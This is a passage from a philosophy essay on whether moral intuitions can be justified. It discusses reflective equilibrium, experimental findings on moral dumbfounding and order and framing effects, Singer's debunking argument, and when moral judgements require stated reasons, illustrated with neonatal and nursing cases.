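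Defenders of wide reflection say that Brandt neglected the process of reflection. Knight thinks Brandt's objection applies mainly to narrow equilibrium. Someone who has considered rival principles, the arguments for them and the relevant sciences seems to have more credible views than someone who has thought about a few cases and contradicts herself about some of them.

That comparison is surely right. But reflection improves the physician's beliefs partly by giving her new evidence, and this evidence has to be credible too. If she gives up a belief about trisomy 18 after seeing new survival figures, those figures are credible because researchers counted births and deaths. If she considers every rival view and still thinks that babies' pain matters, she may have nothing to add except that it still seems true. In that case her intuition has passed the test of wide reflection, but reflection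 hasn't replaced it.

Fanselow offers a more thoroughly coherentist reply. He thinks that when two beliefs conflict, a person should keep whichever contributes more to the coherence of all her beliefs, and that an intuition gets its credibility from this contribution. This also helps decide when an intuition should defeat a theory. In the transplant case, for example, a doctor's intuition against killing the healthy patient may fit with so many of her beliefs about consent, trust and rights that she should give up the theory that requires the killing.

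Fanselow does deny that beliefs need initial credibility, and his rule is sensible for someone whose beliefs are mostly sound. But if the random killer has built enough of his outlook around killing, the same rule requires him to keep his belief in killing and give up any sympathy he still has for his victims.

### Rival coherent systems

The random killer's beliefs form one coherent system among many. Sayre-McCord accepts that for any coherent set of beliefs, another possible set is at least as coherent. He considers someone who often cares about producing happiness, but who also thinks that wilful murder is always wrong and that a sadist's pleasures are worthless. This person may see that a utilitarian's beliefs, organised around a single principle, are more coherent than his own.

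Sayre-McCord doesn't think he must therefore become a utilitarian. The utilitarian's beliefs are coherent, but he has to judge utilitarianism by his own evidence, including his beliefs about murder and sadists. If that evidence counts against utilitarianism on balance, he is justified in rejecting it, and she may be equally justified in accepting it. He calls this relativism about justification, but it isn't relativism about truth, since at least one of them is mistaken.

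Two detectives with different clues can also have justified beliefs that conflict, but they can share their clues. Suppose the physician and a colleague have shared everything they know about the newborn and heard all of each other's arguments, but one still thinks a few conscious months are worth the pain of surgery and the other doesn't. Each can then only say that her view fits better with the judgements she already accepts.

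Scanlon denied that accepting reflective equilibrium requires treating every equilibrium as justified. When he meets someone whose equilibrium differs from his, he asks where they diverged. If she began with different judgements, he asks whether hers were correct and whether she was right to reject his. If they diverged later, he asks whether her revisions were reasonable. He may change his own mind as a result. If he finds nothing wrong on either side, he can conclude that both positions are equally justified. According to Knight, Scanlon regarded this as pluralism rather than relativism, because the judgement that two positions are equally good can be objective.

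Scanlon can therefore refuse to call the random killer justified. But he does so by judging that the killer's starting point is wrong, and the killer could examine Scanlon's starting points and reject them in the same way. Scanlon's test doesn't guarantee an answer to the seminar handout's question about what happens when two people consider each other's reasoning and still disagree. It also isn't a test of coherence, because anyone who asks whether a starting judgement is correct, and not only whether it fits with other judgements, has accepted that starting points affect justification in a way that coherence can't make up for.

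Even a single person may be able to reach several equilibria. Knight notes that a person might fit their principles and judgements together in different combinations, or might settle on one equilibrium this year and another next year without learning any new facts. Rawls acknowledged this possibility but set the question aside.

### DePaul: rational belief without a guarantee

Michael DePaul granted Brandt that reflective equilibrium can't guarantee true beliefs. In his dissertation, *Intuitionism, Reliability and Reflective Equilibrium* (1983), he argued that it is nevertheless the only method that leads to rational moral beliefs.

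The seminar handout sets out his argument as he later developed it. On his account, a person who follows the method resolves each conflict among her beliefs in whatever way seems most likely to be correct once she has taken everything into account. DePaul thinks that anyone who uses a different method must do one of three things:

1. give up reflection altogether
2. reflect, but leave some of her beliefs out of account without any ground for doing so
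3. reflect on everything, but then believe something other than what seems to her most likely to be correct.

He considers each of these irrational. In the first case, the person either keeps whatever beliefs she happens to have or blindly submits to an authority. In the third, she overrides her own best judgement.

DePaul admits that this establishes little. He says that someone with enough "screwy initial beliefs" and odd ways of resolving conflicts could end up accepting almost anything. He also observes that philosophers have used the method for centuries and reached incompatible conclusions, so it isn't reliable. The random killer could be rational in DePaul's sense, because he believes what seems most likely to him after full reflection. Being rational in this sense doesn't settle Brandt's question, which was whether a person's moral beliefs are credible.

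But DePaul's argument creates a difficulty for anyone who sets all moral intuitions aside at the start. If the physician finds it obviously wrong to make a child suffer for nothing, but leaves this intuition out of her deliberations without any reason to distrust it, she is doing the second thing on his list. If she has a reason, such as evidence that intuitions of this kind usually come from prejudice, she can discount the intuition and still follow his method. One question raised in the handout is whether this flexibility makes the method empty. Another problem noted there is that a person can have grounds for giving up a belief without realising it, so she may reflect as carefully as she can and still trust an intuition that she has good reason to reject.

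## Does evidence that intuitions are unreliable favour argument?

People may not know what influences their moral intuitions, so they may trust some that they have good reason to reject. Some psychology experiments suggest that people hold on to moral verdicts they can't defend, and others suggest that merely changing the order or wording of cases can change a verdict. These findings may not be a reason to rely on argument instead, because people need premises to argue from, and the same influences may affect which premises they accept.

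### Keeping a verdict after the reasons run out

In 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed students about several strange stories. In the best known, a brother and sister called Julie and Mark decide to have sex once while travelling together. They use contraception, enjoy the experience and keep it secret. When students objected that the siblings might get hurt or have a child with a genetic disorder, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled out both. At first, 20% of the students thought the act was acceptable. By the end 32% did, but most of the others still condemned it, and some admitted that they couldn't explain why. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding. Haidt later argued that people usually reason about morality like a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge looking for the truth.

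McHugh et al. (2018) point out that for years the direct evidence for dumbfounding came from this one study of 30 people, which never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Later researchers questioned whether the students had really run out of reasons. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) report that people tended not to believe the siblings' act was harmless, even though the story stipulated that it was. Once the researchers excluded everyone who endorsed a reason based on harm or a moral norm, little dumbfounding remained.

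People may also think an act is wrong because it *could* have done harm. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anybody has still acted wrongly. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, found that people condemned acts like Julie and Mark's more strongly when they thought harm had been more likely. Drawing attention to possible harms also made their judgements harsher.

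Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020) that people may endorse a reason without having based their judgement on it. They excluded only participants who had also mentioned the reason themselves and, in two of the three studies, applied it consistently elsewhere. Few did, and the dumbfounding reappeared. The team later found it in samples from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. So dumbfounding probably happens, though how common it is depends on what counts as having a reason.

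Argument can sometimes change people's minds about the siblings. In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene gave people either a strong or a weak argument for tolerating the act. The strong argument persuaded more people than the weak one, but only when they had extra time to think.

None of this shows that the students' verdict was false, or that people should give up every judgement they can't defend. The physician who thinks suffering is bad will run out of reasons too if a colleague keeps asking why. Dumbfounding can be a sign of prejudice or of having reached a belief too basic to have further support.

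### Does the order of cases change philosophers' verdicts?

We might expect professional philosophers to have more stable intuitions, since they spend years thinking about difficult cases. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, and Fiery Cushman, a psychologist, tested this with two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a bystander intervenes. In *Switch*, she can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In *Push*, she can stop it by pushing someone into its path.

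For Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, the question was whether people who saw the same cases in a different order would judge them differently. Schwitzgebel (2011) reports the percentage in each group who gave both acts the same moral rating:

| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
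| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who saw Push first tended to condemn it and then judge Switch almost as harshly. Those who saw Switch first were more likely to accept it but still condemned Push. The order affected the philosophers' judgments at least as much as everyone else's.

Regina Rini questioned these results, because philosophers who already knew the trolley problem should have remembered their earlier answers. Perhaps the ones who changed their ratings had no settled opinion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed a second study partly to test this, and published it in 2015 as *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to reflect on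 arguments and alternative descriptions, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

The order effect appeared again. Across all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch equally when Switch came first, and 45% when Push came first. The researchers found no evidence that reflection, familiarity with the cases, expertise or a previously stable opinion reduced the effect. Rini replied that people might be reluctant to call their own professional opinions unstable, so their answers may not identify which philosophers had stable opinions.

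Schwitzgebel (2015) discusses a different objection from Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood, that someone who judges the second case differently after seeing the first may have learned something. That is a reasonable worry about beginners, but Schwitzgebel thinks it unlikely that many experts learned anything from such a short questionnaire that would justify changing their verdicts. Horne and Livengood also note that order affects perception, yet we don't stop trusting perception because of it. Schwitzgebel agrees, and says that what matters is how large and common the effects are.

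A later study by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists for five kinds of bias and found them slightly less susceptible than other people to some of these. In Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), the researchers conclude that this supports at best a "piecemeal" defence of expertise, in which philosophers may be better at resisting certain influences in certain circumstances.

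### Do their principles change too?

If the order of cases changes only people's verdicts, they could perhaps correct the mistake by applying a principle. Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore also asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. Many philosophers use it to explain why pushing the person is worse than flipping the switch.

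In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) describes a larger effect when the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck. When the order of both pairs encouraged philosophers to distinguish between the cases, 70% endorsed the doctrine, but only 28% did when both orders encouraged them to treat the cases alike. Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophical skill often seems to be skill in choosing principles that rationalise a verdict after the fact.

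But the effect of order on principles did not appear in the 2015 study. The figures were 59% with Switch first and 62% with Push or a similar case first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That study used different accompanying cases and told half the participants to reflect, and only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original ones. It is therefore only weak evidence that the first result was a fluke, but the first result is no longer strong evidence that order usually changes philosophers' principles.

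The second study did find another influence. Instead of Push, some participants saw *Drop*, in which the agent pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path without touching him. Participants were later asked whether it is morally better or worse to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way. Among philosophers, 32% of those who had seen Drop said it was better, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. So a case can affect which principle a philosopher accepts, even if the order of cases turns out not to affect whether philosophers endorse the doctrine of double effect.

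This creates a problem for anyone who hopes to correct intuitions by stating principles. Suppose the newborn's physicians discuss the boy with Klinefelter's syndrome before the anencephalic infant, and that order makes them more inclined to think surgeons should operate on the girl with trisomy 18. If they then adopt the principle that doctors should operate on any conscious baby, the order of the discussion has still influenced their decision, even if they state the principle and apply it carefully.

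Stating the principle still helps, because a colleague can test it on babies whom nobody had in mind. Choosing a principle to fit a verdict is also not a fault in itself. People do this whenever they seek reflective equilibrium, and a principle chosen after the fact may be correct. But it is a mistake to count the principle as independent support for a verdict that led them to adopt it.

### How common are framing effects?

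In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the researchers described the results as lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme, but only 22% chose it when told that 400 people would die under it.

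*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this general kind, with 49,564 participants. In experiments that showed each group a different wording, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. But small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the published literature, and adjusting for this lowered the estimate to 0.22. If the answers in both groups followed bell curves of the same width, an effect of 0.22 would mean that about 59% of one group were above the other group's average, compared with 50% if wording made no difference.

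An average effect of this size gives only a minimum for how many people's answers depend on order. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study, the proportion of philosophers who rated the two trolley cases equally was 19 percentage points higher when Push came first. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 19% of philosophers would answer differently in the two orders. Each of them would be wrong in one order, so order alone would produce an average error rate of at least 9.5%. Both figures could be higher, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

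Moral judgements also change over time. In a study described in Imperfect Cognitions' *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked people to judge the same sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. On average, 49% of ratings changed, but only 14% changed enough to count as a different verdict. Measurement error may explain some of these changes.

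The effects are also uneven. *Order effects in moral judgment (2012)* argues that order affects only verdicts about acts that people normally find acceptable, and only when they come directly after an act that people find unacceptable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study partly fits this pattern. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the rating for Switch rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second, while the rating for Push fell only from 5.5 to 5.2. These results don't require us to conclude that our confidence that torturing a cat is wrong depends on what we were thinking about a minute earlier.

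### Sinnott-Armstrong: every intuition needs confirmation

Sinnott-Armstrong uses this evidence to argue that no moral intuition is justified non-inferentially. His argument, which he set out in *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008), runs roughly as follows:

1. Order and wording often change people's moral verdicts without changing anything morally relevant.
2. When this happens, at least one of the conflicting verdicts is wrong.
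3. So moral intuitions in general have a considerable chance of being wrong.
4. Anyone who ought to know this should not trust a particular intuition without some reason to think that it is more reliable than the rest.
5. That reason would provide inferential support, so the intuition would not be justified non-inferentially.

Suppose a nurse knows that many of the thermometers in her drawer are faulty. She picks one and it reads 38 °C. Even if this one works, she shouldn't rely on it until she has checked it.

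The philosopher Joshua May objected that framing affects only a minority of moral judgements, and those only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute his estimates and argue that framing would be a problem even if he were right. How much error matters depends on the stakes, since an error rate of 10% might be tolerable in a seminar but not in a decision about whether a baby will live.

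But the fourth step treats all moral intuitions as equally likely to be unreliable. If the nurse knows that only the blue thermometers are faulty, she can trust a red one. The experiments mostly concern dilemmas in which someone must choose between deaths, and the order of the cases barely affected even the verdict on Push. Sinnott-Armstrong can answer that knowing which intuitions are reliable is itself a reason for trusting them, so they are no longer justified non-inferentially.

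Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow reject that answer in *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* because they think it relies on a doubtful view of how evidence defeats a belief. For example, a woman sees a red wall, then hears that a red light may be shining on it. She checks and finds that the light is white. This removes a reason for doubt, but she still believes the wall is red because she can see it. Similarly, a physician might need evidence that order has not misled her, without that evidence becoming her grounds for thinking cruelty is wrong.

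This seems right, though it gives intuitionists less than they might want. The physician may still need to do the checking Sinnott-Armstrong recommends before she can trust her intuition about a hard case.

### What could confirm an intuition?

As Hermann (2017) explains, Sinnott-Armstrong thinks every moral belief needs inferential confirmation. To confirm her intuition that it would be wrong to operate, the newborn's physician could infer it from the principle that doctors should not cause a baby pain for little benefit. But if every moral belief needs confirmation, so does that principle, and the regress argument applies again.

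An argument can't make its conclusion more secure than its premises unless something else supports the conclusion. McDonald and colleagues write that their findings don't leave all moral judgements unjustified, because people can still justify them through inference. This defence is incomplete, because the moral premises of those inferences come from people whose intuitions are supposed to be untrustworthy.

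Some ways of confirming an intuition don't require a further moral premise about the case. The physician could read the same file with the survival figure given first as a 10% chance of living for a year and then as a 90% chance of dying within it. She could also reconsider the question a week later. If her verdict stays the same, she has some evidence that wording and mood didn't produce it. But a stable verdict can still be wrong, and to rule that out she would have to rely on other moral judgements, just as she would to show that she judges best when calm.

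She could instead look for agreement among many doubtful intuitions, which might support one another as the two independent witnesses did. Sinnott-Armstrong could accept this and still hold that no intuition is justified on its own. But then the intuitions would still contribute to the justification, which the replacement claim denies. Even if his argument succeeds in showing that intuitions need further support, it doesn't show that anything can replace them.

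He could also accept that we may have no justified moral beliefs. That would be consistent, but a strange reason to prefer argument to intuition, since moral arguments would fail too.

### Singer's argument from the footbridge

Peter Singer uses psychology more selectively. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he argues that we should discount the intuition against pushing someone in front of a trolley but keep the judgement that five deaths are worse than one. His evidence comes from Joshua Greene, who studied people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas.

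In a 2001 paper, Greene and colleagues reported two brain-imaging experiments with nine people each. Dilemmas like Push, which involve close personal violence, produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion than dilemmas like Switch. The few people who approved of personal violence also took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome an emotional reaction. Greene proposed that automatic emotional responses tend to support rules against harming people, while slower reasoning tends to support doing whatever has the best results.

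Singer added an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people lived in small groups and could harm one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. They may have evolved a strong emotional reaction against doing this. Nobody could kill by flipping a switch, so no similar reaction to that would have evolved. Singer thought it made no moral difference whether a way of killing was available to our distant ancestors, so he concluded that the reaction gives us no reason to think pushing is worse.

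The evidence for Greene's theory is now mixed. In 2009, Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed his data on response times and found that his result depended on a few dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected the violent act. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined the results of experiments designed to increase or reduce deliberation. The average effect on people's judgements was in the direction Greene predicted but not statistically significant.

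The claim that physical force affects people's judgements has held up better. Bence Bago and colleagues tested it in 45 countries in 2022 and found the effect in every cultural region they compared. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study, participants gave Push an average rating of 5.3, Drop 4.5 and Switch 3.7, so replacing a push with a lever removed about half of the difference between Push and Switch.

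### Berker's reply

Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that Singer and Greene need a moral judgement to get from these findings to their conclusion. A brain scan can't show that an emotional response is mistaken. Fear is emotional, and it is often a good guide to danger. An evolutionary explanation isn't enough either, because we probably also evolved to think that suffering is bad and that it is better for more members of our group to survive. If having evolved discredits a moral judgement, it discredits these judgements too.

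The argument is much stronger if Singer says that people are responding to a morally irrelevant factor, namely whether the killer is close to the victim. But to say that closeness is irrelevant is to make a moral claim. Berker thinks the argument depends on this claim and that neuroscience adds nothing. If we already know that closeness doesn't matter, we can object to any verdict that relies on it without evidence from brain scans.

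Berker is right that the argument needs a moral premise, but he seems to go too far if he means that no experiment could help. A philosopher may believe that she condemns Push because it uses a person as a means, and be surprised to learn how much her verdict changes when a lever replaces the push. Greene later defended this more modest use of science. An experiment can show what we are responding to, and we can then ask whether it should matter.

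The result still doesn't justify discounting the whole intuition. Drop, like Push, involves using a person as a means, and participants rated it worse than Switch even though it involves no physical contact. Singer's explanation applies mainly to the half of the difference that the lever removed. To dismiss the other half, he needs to argue that using a person as a means doesn't matter morally either, which is what he and his opponents disagree about.

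The findings about order are also awkward for Singer. The verdict on Push, which he wants to discount, changed less than the verdict on Switch, which he wants to keep. That doesn't prove the verdict on Push is correct, since a prejudice can be very stable. But if we discount intuitions because they are unstable, we have more reason to discount the verdict on Switch than the verdict on Push.

### The axioms Singer keeps

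Singer never proposed to do without intuition altogether. He thinks the judgement that one death is better than five is a rational intuition, similar to the axioms Sidgwick regarded as self-evident. According to Folke Tersman's *Fresh Air?*, Singer also thinks the psychological evidence casts doubt on reflective equilibrium, because that method treats considered judgements as evidence. So he accepts only the weak form of the replacement claim.

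Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer developed this view in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012). Much as Sidgwick did, they require careful reflection and agreement among careful thinkers before an intuition counts as having the highest degree of reliability. They also require that there be no plausible explanation of the intuition as the product of evolution or some other process that doesn't track truth.

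De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that Sidgwick's principle that everyone's good matters equally meets the third condition. Evolution would explain why we favour our children, our friends and people who might return a favour. It is much harder to see how evolution could have produced a belief that a stranger's good matters equally. They conclude that we know this principle through reason.

This is a promising way to select intuitions, but the principle doesn't tell us what anyone's good consists of. Guy Kahane pointed out in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that our beliefs about what is good or bad for us, such as the belief that pain is bad, have obvious evolutionary explanations. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer reject all intuitions with such explanations, they may have to care equally about everyone's good without knowing whether pain is bad for anyone. If they keep the belief that pain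 is bad because it seems true on reflection, their opponents can defend the belief that it is wrong to push people in front of trolleys in the same way.

They can answer that we know from experience how bad pain is, while we have no similar experience of the wrongness of pushing. That is a real difference, but a physician who feels a pain and knows what it is like still has to judge that it gives other people a reason to relieve it.

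Generality doesn't protect an intuition from distortion either. The doctrine of double effect is a general principle, and in 2012 the percentage of philosophers who accepted it ranged from 28% to 70% depending on the order of the cases. These experiments didn't test Sidgwick's axiom, which may be more stable, but we can't infer that from its generality and would have to establish it separately.

### Replacing, selecting or distrusting

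The experiments give people good reason to doubt some intuitions, especially verdicts on unfamiliar dilemmas that they have considered in only one order. They don't favour argument over intuition as such, because anyone who argues from a moral premise needs a reason to accept it. If order or wording influenced which premise they chose, a valid argument will carry the mistake into the conclusion.

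It would also be a mistake to distrust both intuition and argument completely. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results are evidence of unreliability only if the order in which people see two cases doesn't affect whether the acts in them are wrong. Hardly anyone doubts this, but it is a judgement about what matters morally. Singer likewise has to judge that closeness is morally irrelevant. Someone who trusted no moral judgements could still describe how people's verdicts change, but she would have no grounds for calling the changes moral errors.

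The evidence best supports selecting among intuitions. Huemer holds that seemings justify beliefs until we have reason to doubt them, and an order effect can be such a reason. People seeking wide reflective equilibrium should include the psychology of bias among the background theories they consider. On either approach, the newborn's physicians could change the order in which they discuss Strong's two paradigms, describe the girl's chances in terms of both survival and death, and give less weight to verdicts that depend on the order or wording.

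They would still miss any mistake that doesn't depend on presentation, such as the old assumption that trisomy 18 by itself rules out surgery.

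## Can a moral judgement be justified if its reasons cannot be stated?

Some of the students who condemned Julie and Mark but couldn't say why may simply have been prejudiced. But people can also be right without being able to say why. Suppose an experienced nurse comes in while two colleagues are washing an elderly patient. They are gentle, they follow the procedure, and the patient doesn't complain. She sees at once that they are humiliating him, and she is right. When they ask what they are doing wrong, she says it's their tone, then realises they are speaking pleasantly and it must be something else.

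### Being justified and justifying

In an influential 1985 paper, the philosopher William Alston distinguished being justified in a belief from justifying it. Lecture notes from UC Davis explain that being justified is a state a person is in, whereas justifying is something she does to show that her belief is true or justified. The nurse hasn't justified her belief to her colleagues, but she may still be justified in holding it.

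Alston thought philosophers often confuse being justified in a belief with having justified it. The word "justified" makes this easy to do, since a painted fence is one that somebody has painted, and a justified belief sounds like one that somebody has justified. Alston argued that if knowledge always required justifying the belief, we would know very little. A four-year-old who sees a dog in the garden knows it is there, though she couldn't defend her belief to a sceptic.

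The replacement claim looks much stronger to someone who runs the two together. She might argue:

1. A moral judgement is justified only if the person who makes it can justify it to others.
2. To justify it to others, she has to give reasons that they can check.
3. An intuition is not a reason that others can check.
4. So a judgement that rests only on an intuition is not justified.

The claim that a judgement is justified only if its reasons can be stated sounds obvious if "justified" means "defensible to others". But then it follows only that someone who can't state her reasons can't defend her judgement to others, which an intuitionist can accept. If the conclusion is supposed to count against her holding the judgement at all, "justified" has to mean that she is justified in holding it, and the claim needs an argument.

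One argument is that moral judgements affect other people in ways that beliefs about dogs usually don't. If the nurse reports her colleagues to a manager, the colleagues can fairly complain that nobody has told them what they did. But that complaint is about how she uses her judgement, not whether she should believe it.

A better argument is that people who can't give reasons are often wrong. Another nurse might "just see" that a teenage mother is unfit to look after her baby, and an observer might find it hard to tell which nurse to trust. Being unable to give reasons is therefore some evidence that a judgement is unjustified. There may also be evidence on the other side. If someone asked patients afterwards how they had felt, the first nurse might turn out to be nearly always right. (Even this check is imperfect, because staff can humiliate a patient with dementia without his noticing.)

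The nurse may also have reasons that she can't put into words. Perhaps she is responding to the way her colleagues chat across the patient about their weekend and lift his arms without telling him. If she tacitly inferred her judgement from this, it isn't an intuition, and a more articulate colleague could state her reasons for her. Her case then refutes the view that people must be able to state their own reasons, but not the replacement claim, which requires only that stated reasons could justify the judgement. To refute that claim, an intuitionist has to turn to the colleague's own judgement that it is humiliating to treat someone like this, for which she may have no further reason to give.

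### Williams on public and private reasoning

Bernard Williams thought that the demand for stated reasons had spread from public life into personal deliberation, where it does harm. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams (1985) rejects as "utterly baseless" an assumption much like Sidgwick's, that nobody can rationally weigh two considerations without a third by which to compare them. People compare jobs, holidays and companions all the time, and reach conclusions they regard as reasonable without any common measure.

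Williams argues that if the assumption were only an intellectual mistake, people's own experience would have corrected it, so he looks for a social explanation. He thinks people in the modern world have modelled personal deliberation on an understanding of public rationality that requires every decision to rest on "grounds that can be discursively explained". They then get the causation backwards and suppose that public life has adopted an ideal of reason that existed independently. He adds that public bodies don't meet the requirement to explain their decisions in this way, and that the requirement probably does little to make them answerable.

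Suppose a woman thinks about her father's wishes, her work and her children, and decides to look after him at home. If she can't say exactly why his wishes mattered more than her work, Williams wouldn't conclude that she has deliberated badly.

Williams's history of the demand doesn't show that the demand is mistaken, any more than an evolutionary history of pain shows that pain isn't bad. People can also state their reasons without having a common currency for comparing them. The woman has no scale on which to measure her father's wishes against her career, but she can say that strangers frighten him and that her employer will let her work part-time. Williams needs the further claim that people can decide reasonably even when the reasons they can state don't settle the matter. His example of choosing a companion supports this quite well, since few people could list reasons that would pick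 out their closest friend.

Williams thought argument was still needed. In his preface he suggests that ethical thought has suffered from treating reason as discursive rationality, but says that a philosopher who claims this should argue for it in an orderly way. These views are consistent, because he was trying to convince his readers, and convincing people requires offering them something they can follow.

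### Nussbaum's reply

Martha Nussbaum answered Williams in *Why Practice Needs Ethical Theory*. Cueni and Queloz (2021), in *Whence the Demand for Ethical Theory?*, report her joke that Williams seemed to think that without theory "we will be left with people like Bernard Williams", who are self-critical and alert to distortions in their own experience. She replied that most people already live by theories, many of them crude, and need good theories to drive out the bad ones.

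She gave three practical reasons for having theory. It helps people recognise bad theories and distorted practices, corrects for selfish desires and passions, and puts ethical ideas into a form that can shape laws and institutions. The second nurse, who "just saw" that the teenage mother was unfit, may be relying on a crude theory about young mothers without realising it. If she had to state it, she might be embarrassed by how little supports it.

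Cueni and Queloz agree that these needs are real but doubt that they call for a full ethical theory. Someone who thinks it wrong to cause unnecessary suffering does not need to consult Kant or Mill to notice that this belief conflicts with her support for industrial meat production. Cueni and Queloz recommend finding out what is wrong with a discriminatory hiring policy by examining whose interests it serves and whether employers believe the reasons they give.

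This reply seems fair, because a few stated reasons and some honest reflection can often meet Nussbaum's first two needs. But it also concedes a good deal to Nussbaum. The second nurse does need to say, if only to herself, what she has against the mother, and Williams's complaint about public standards does not excuse her from doing so.

### Where the demand arises

Cueni and Queloz explain the demand for stated reasons by asking what people need it for. People who live together and have different values need a peaceful way to settle their conflicts. Whoever enforces the results has power over the others. In modern liberal democracies, people generally accept such power as legitimate only if officials use it impartially and reasonably. Villagers might trust a judge because they know her, but in a large society most people will never meet the judge, so they need another way to check that she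 isn't favouring her friends. She can provide one by stating her principles and applying them consistently.

How much a person has to state depends on who must justify what, and to whom. In the most demanding version, everyone must be able to decide every conceivable case consistently, in terms that make sense to anyone. That would require something like utilitarianism or Kant's theory. In the version that Cueni and Queloz defend, people with public authority must decide the cases that actually arise, consistently with past cases, in terms that make sense to their own community. They point out that even the US Supreme Court decides only cases that come before it, tries to settle as few future cases as it can, and answers to the citizens of one country.

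The nurse can ask her colleagues to stop, or finish washing the patient herself, simply because of what she sees. But to discipline them, the hospital has to say what they did, so that they can answer the charge and other staff can avoid doing the same.

Cueni and Queloz think that extending this requirement to private life has a drawback. Williams wrote in an earlier essay that a worthwhile life depends on people who "feel more than they can say, and grasp more than they can explain". Someone who had to justify every act of friendship by stated principles would probably be a worse friend. But Cueni and Queloz say that private individuals should accept more of the requirement the more they want to influence public decisions.

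The parents of the newborn girl with trisomy 18 are harder to place. They are deciding for their own family, but they have great power over somebody who can't object or leave. If power creates the need for accountability, they seem to owe the physicians some explanation, though not a theory. They might say that they have watched her struggle after every procedure and don't want to put her through another. The physicians can check this with the staff who care for her, even if the parents can't say exactly how much suffering would be too much.

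### Decisions that bind other people

An ethics committee, a court or a legislature makes decisions that other people have to live with. In *Public Moral Discourse*, the philosopher Dan Brock (1995) says it would be odd for a national commission that advises on medical ethics to announce that it had found, by six votes to five, that patients have a moral right to refuse life-sustaining treatment. Legislators can reasonably settle whether to build a park by counting votes. They can also pass a law about life-sustaining treatment by majority vote, but the vote doesn't show that the law is just. Brock thinks people have to look at the arguments to determine that.

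An American commission proposed a legal definition of death that nearly every state adopted. It argued for a "whole brain" definition and against a "higher brain" one, under which a person dies when she permanently loses the capacity for consciousness. Because the commission gave its reasons, others could work out what they implied. Under a higher-brain definition, for example, doctors might have to count a breathing infant with anencephaly as dead. Someone who finds this unacceptable can make a specific objection, which she couldn't have made if the commission had published only its verdict.

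Brock doesn't expect a commission to give a complete justification. A report on euthanasia should explain when killing is wrong in medicine and answer the main objections, but needn't discuss war or capital punishment. He thinks a person's moral judgements ultimately depend on what she is prepared, on reflection, to accept and live by.

Stated reasons are useful even when they don't fully justify a judgement. Suppose a hospital committee refuses to offer the newborn girl surgery. If it cites her chance of surviving a year, her parents can ask whether the figure includes untreated babies. If it cites her impairment, they can ask why it approved surgery for another child with a similar impairment. They may win their appeal on either point without learning what ultimately makes a short life worth living. The committee may also reason more carefully if it knows it will have to answer such questions.

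The published reasons may not be the ones that led the members to their decision. *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*, an article on committees that approve research, finds that reviewers combine official principles with subjective judgement, and that the pace of meetings leaves little time to reflect. Reviewers reflected on their decisions more readily in interviews afterwards. A committee that writes up its reasons after a hurried meeting may therefore be rationalising. The parents can still test those reasons, and if they are bad, the committee has to find better ones or change its decision.

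### Does intuition end discussion?

Critics of intuition often say that it ends discussion. Brock contrasts moral judgements with a preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla. Someone who prefers chocolate may have nothing to say except that it tastes better to her, and nobody minds. But when two people disagree about euthanasia, he thinks that saying it is right or wrong should be only the start of their discussion. If a surgeon on the hospital committee says only that operating "just seems wrong", and another surgeon has the opposite intuition, the committee may defer to whichever is more senior.

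An intuitionist can reply that her theory is about what justifies beliefs, not how people should conduct discussions. The surgeon may be justified in her belief and still owe the parents a more helpful response. She can also look for arguments, since, as Audi observed, arguments may support even a self-evident claim.

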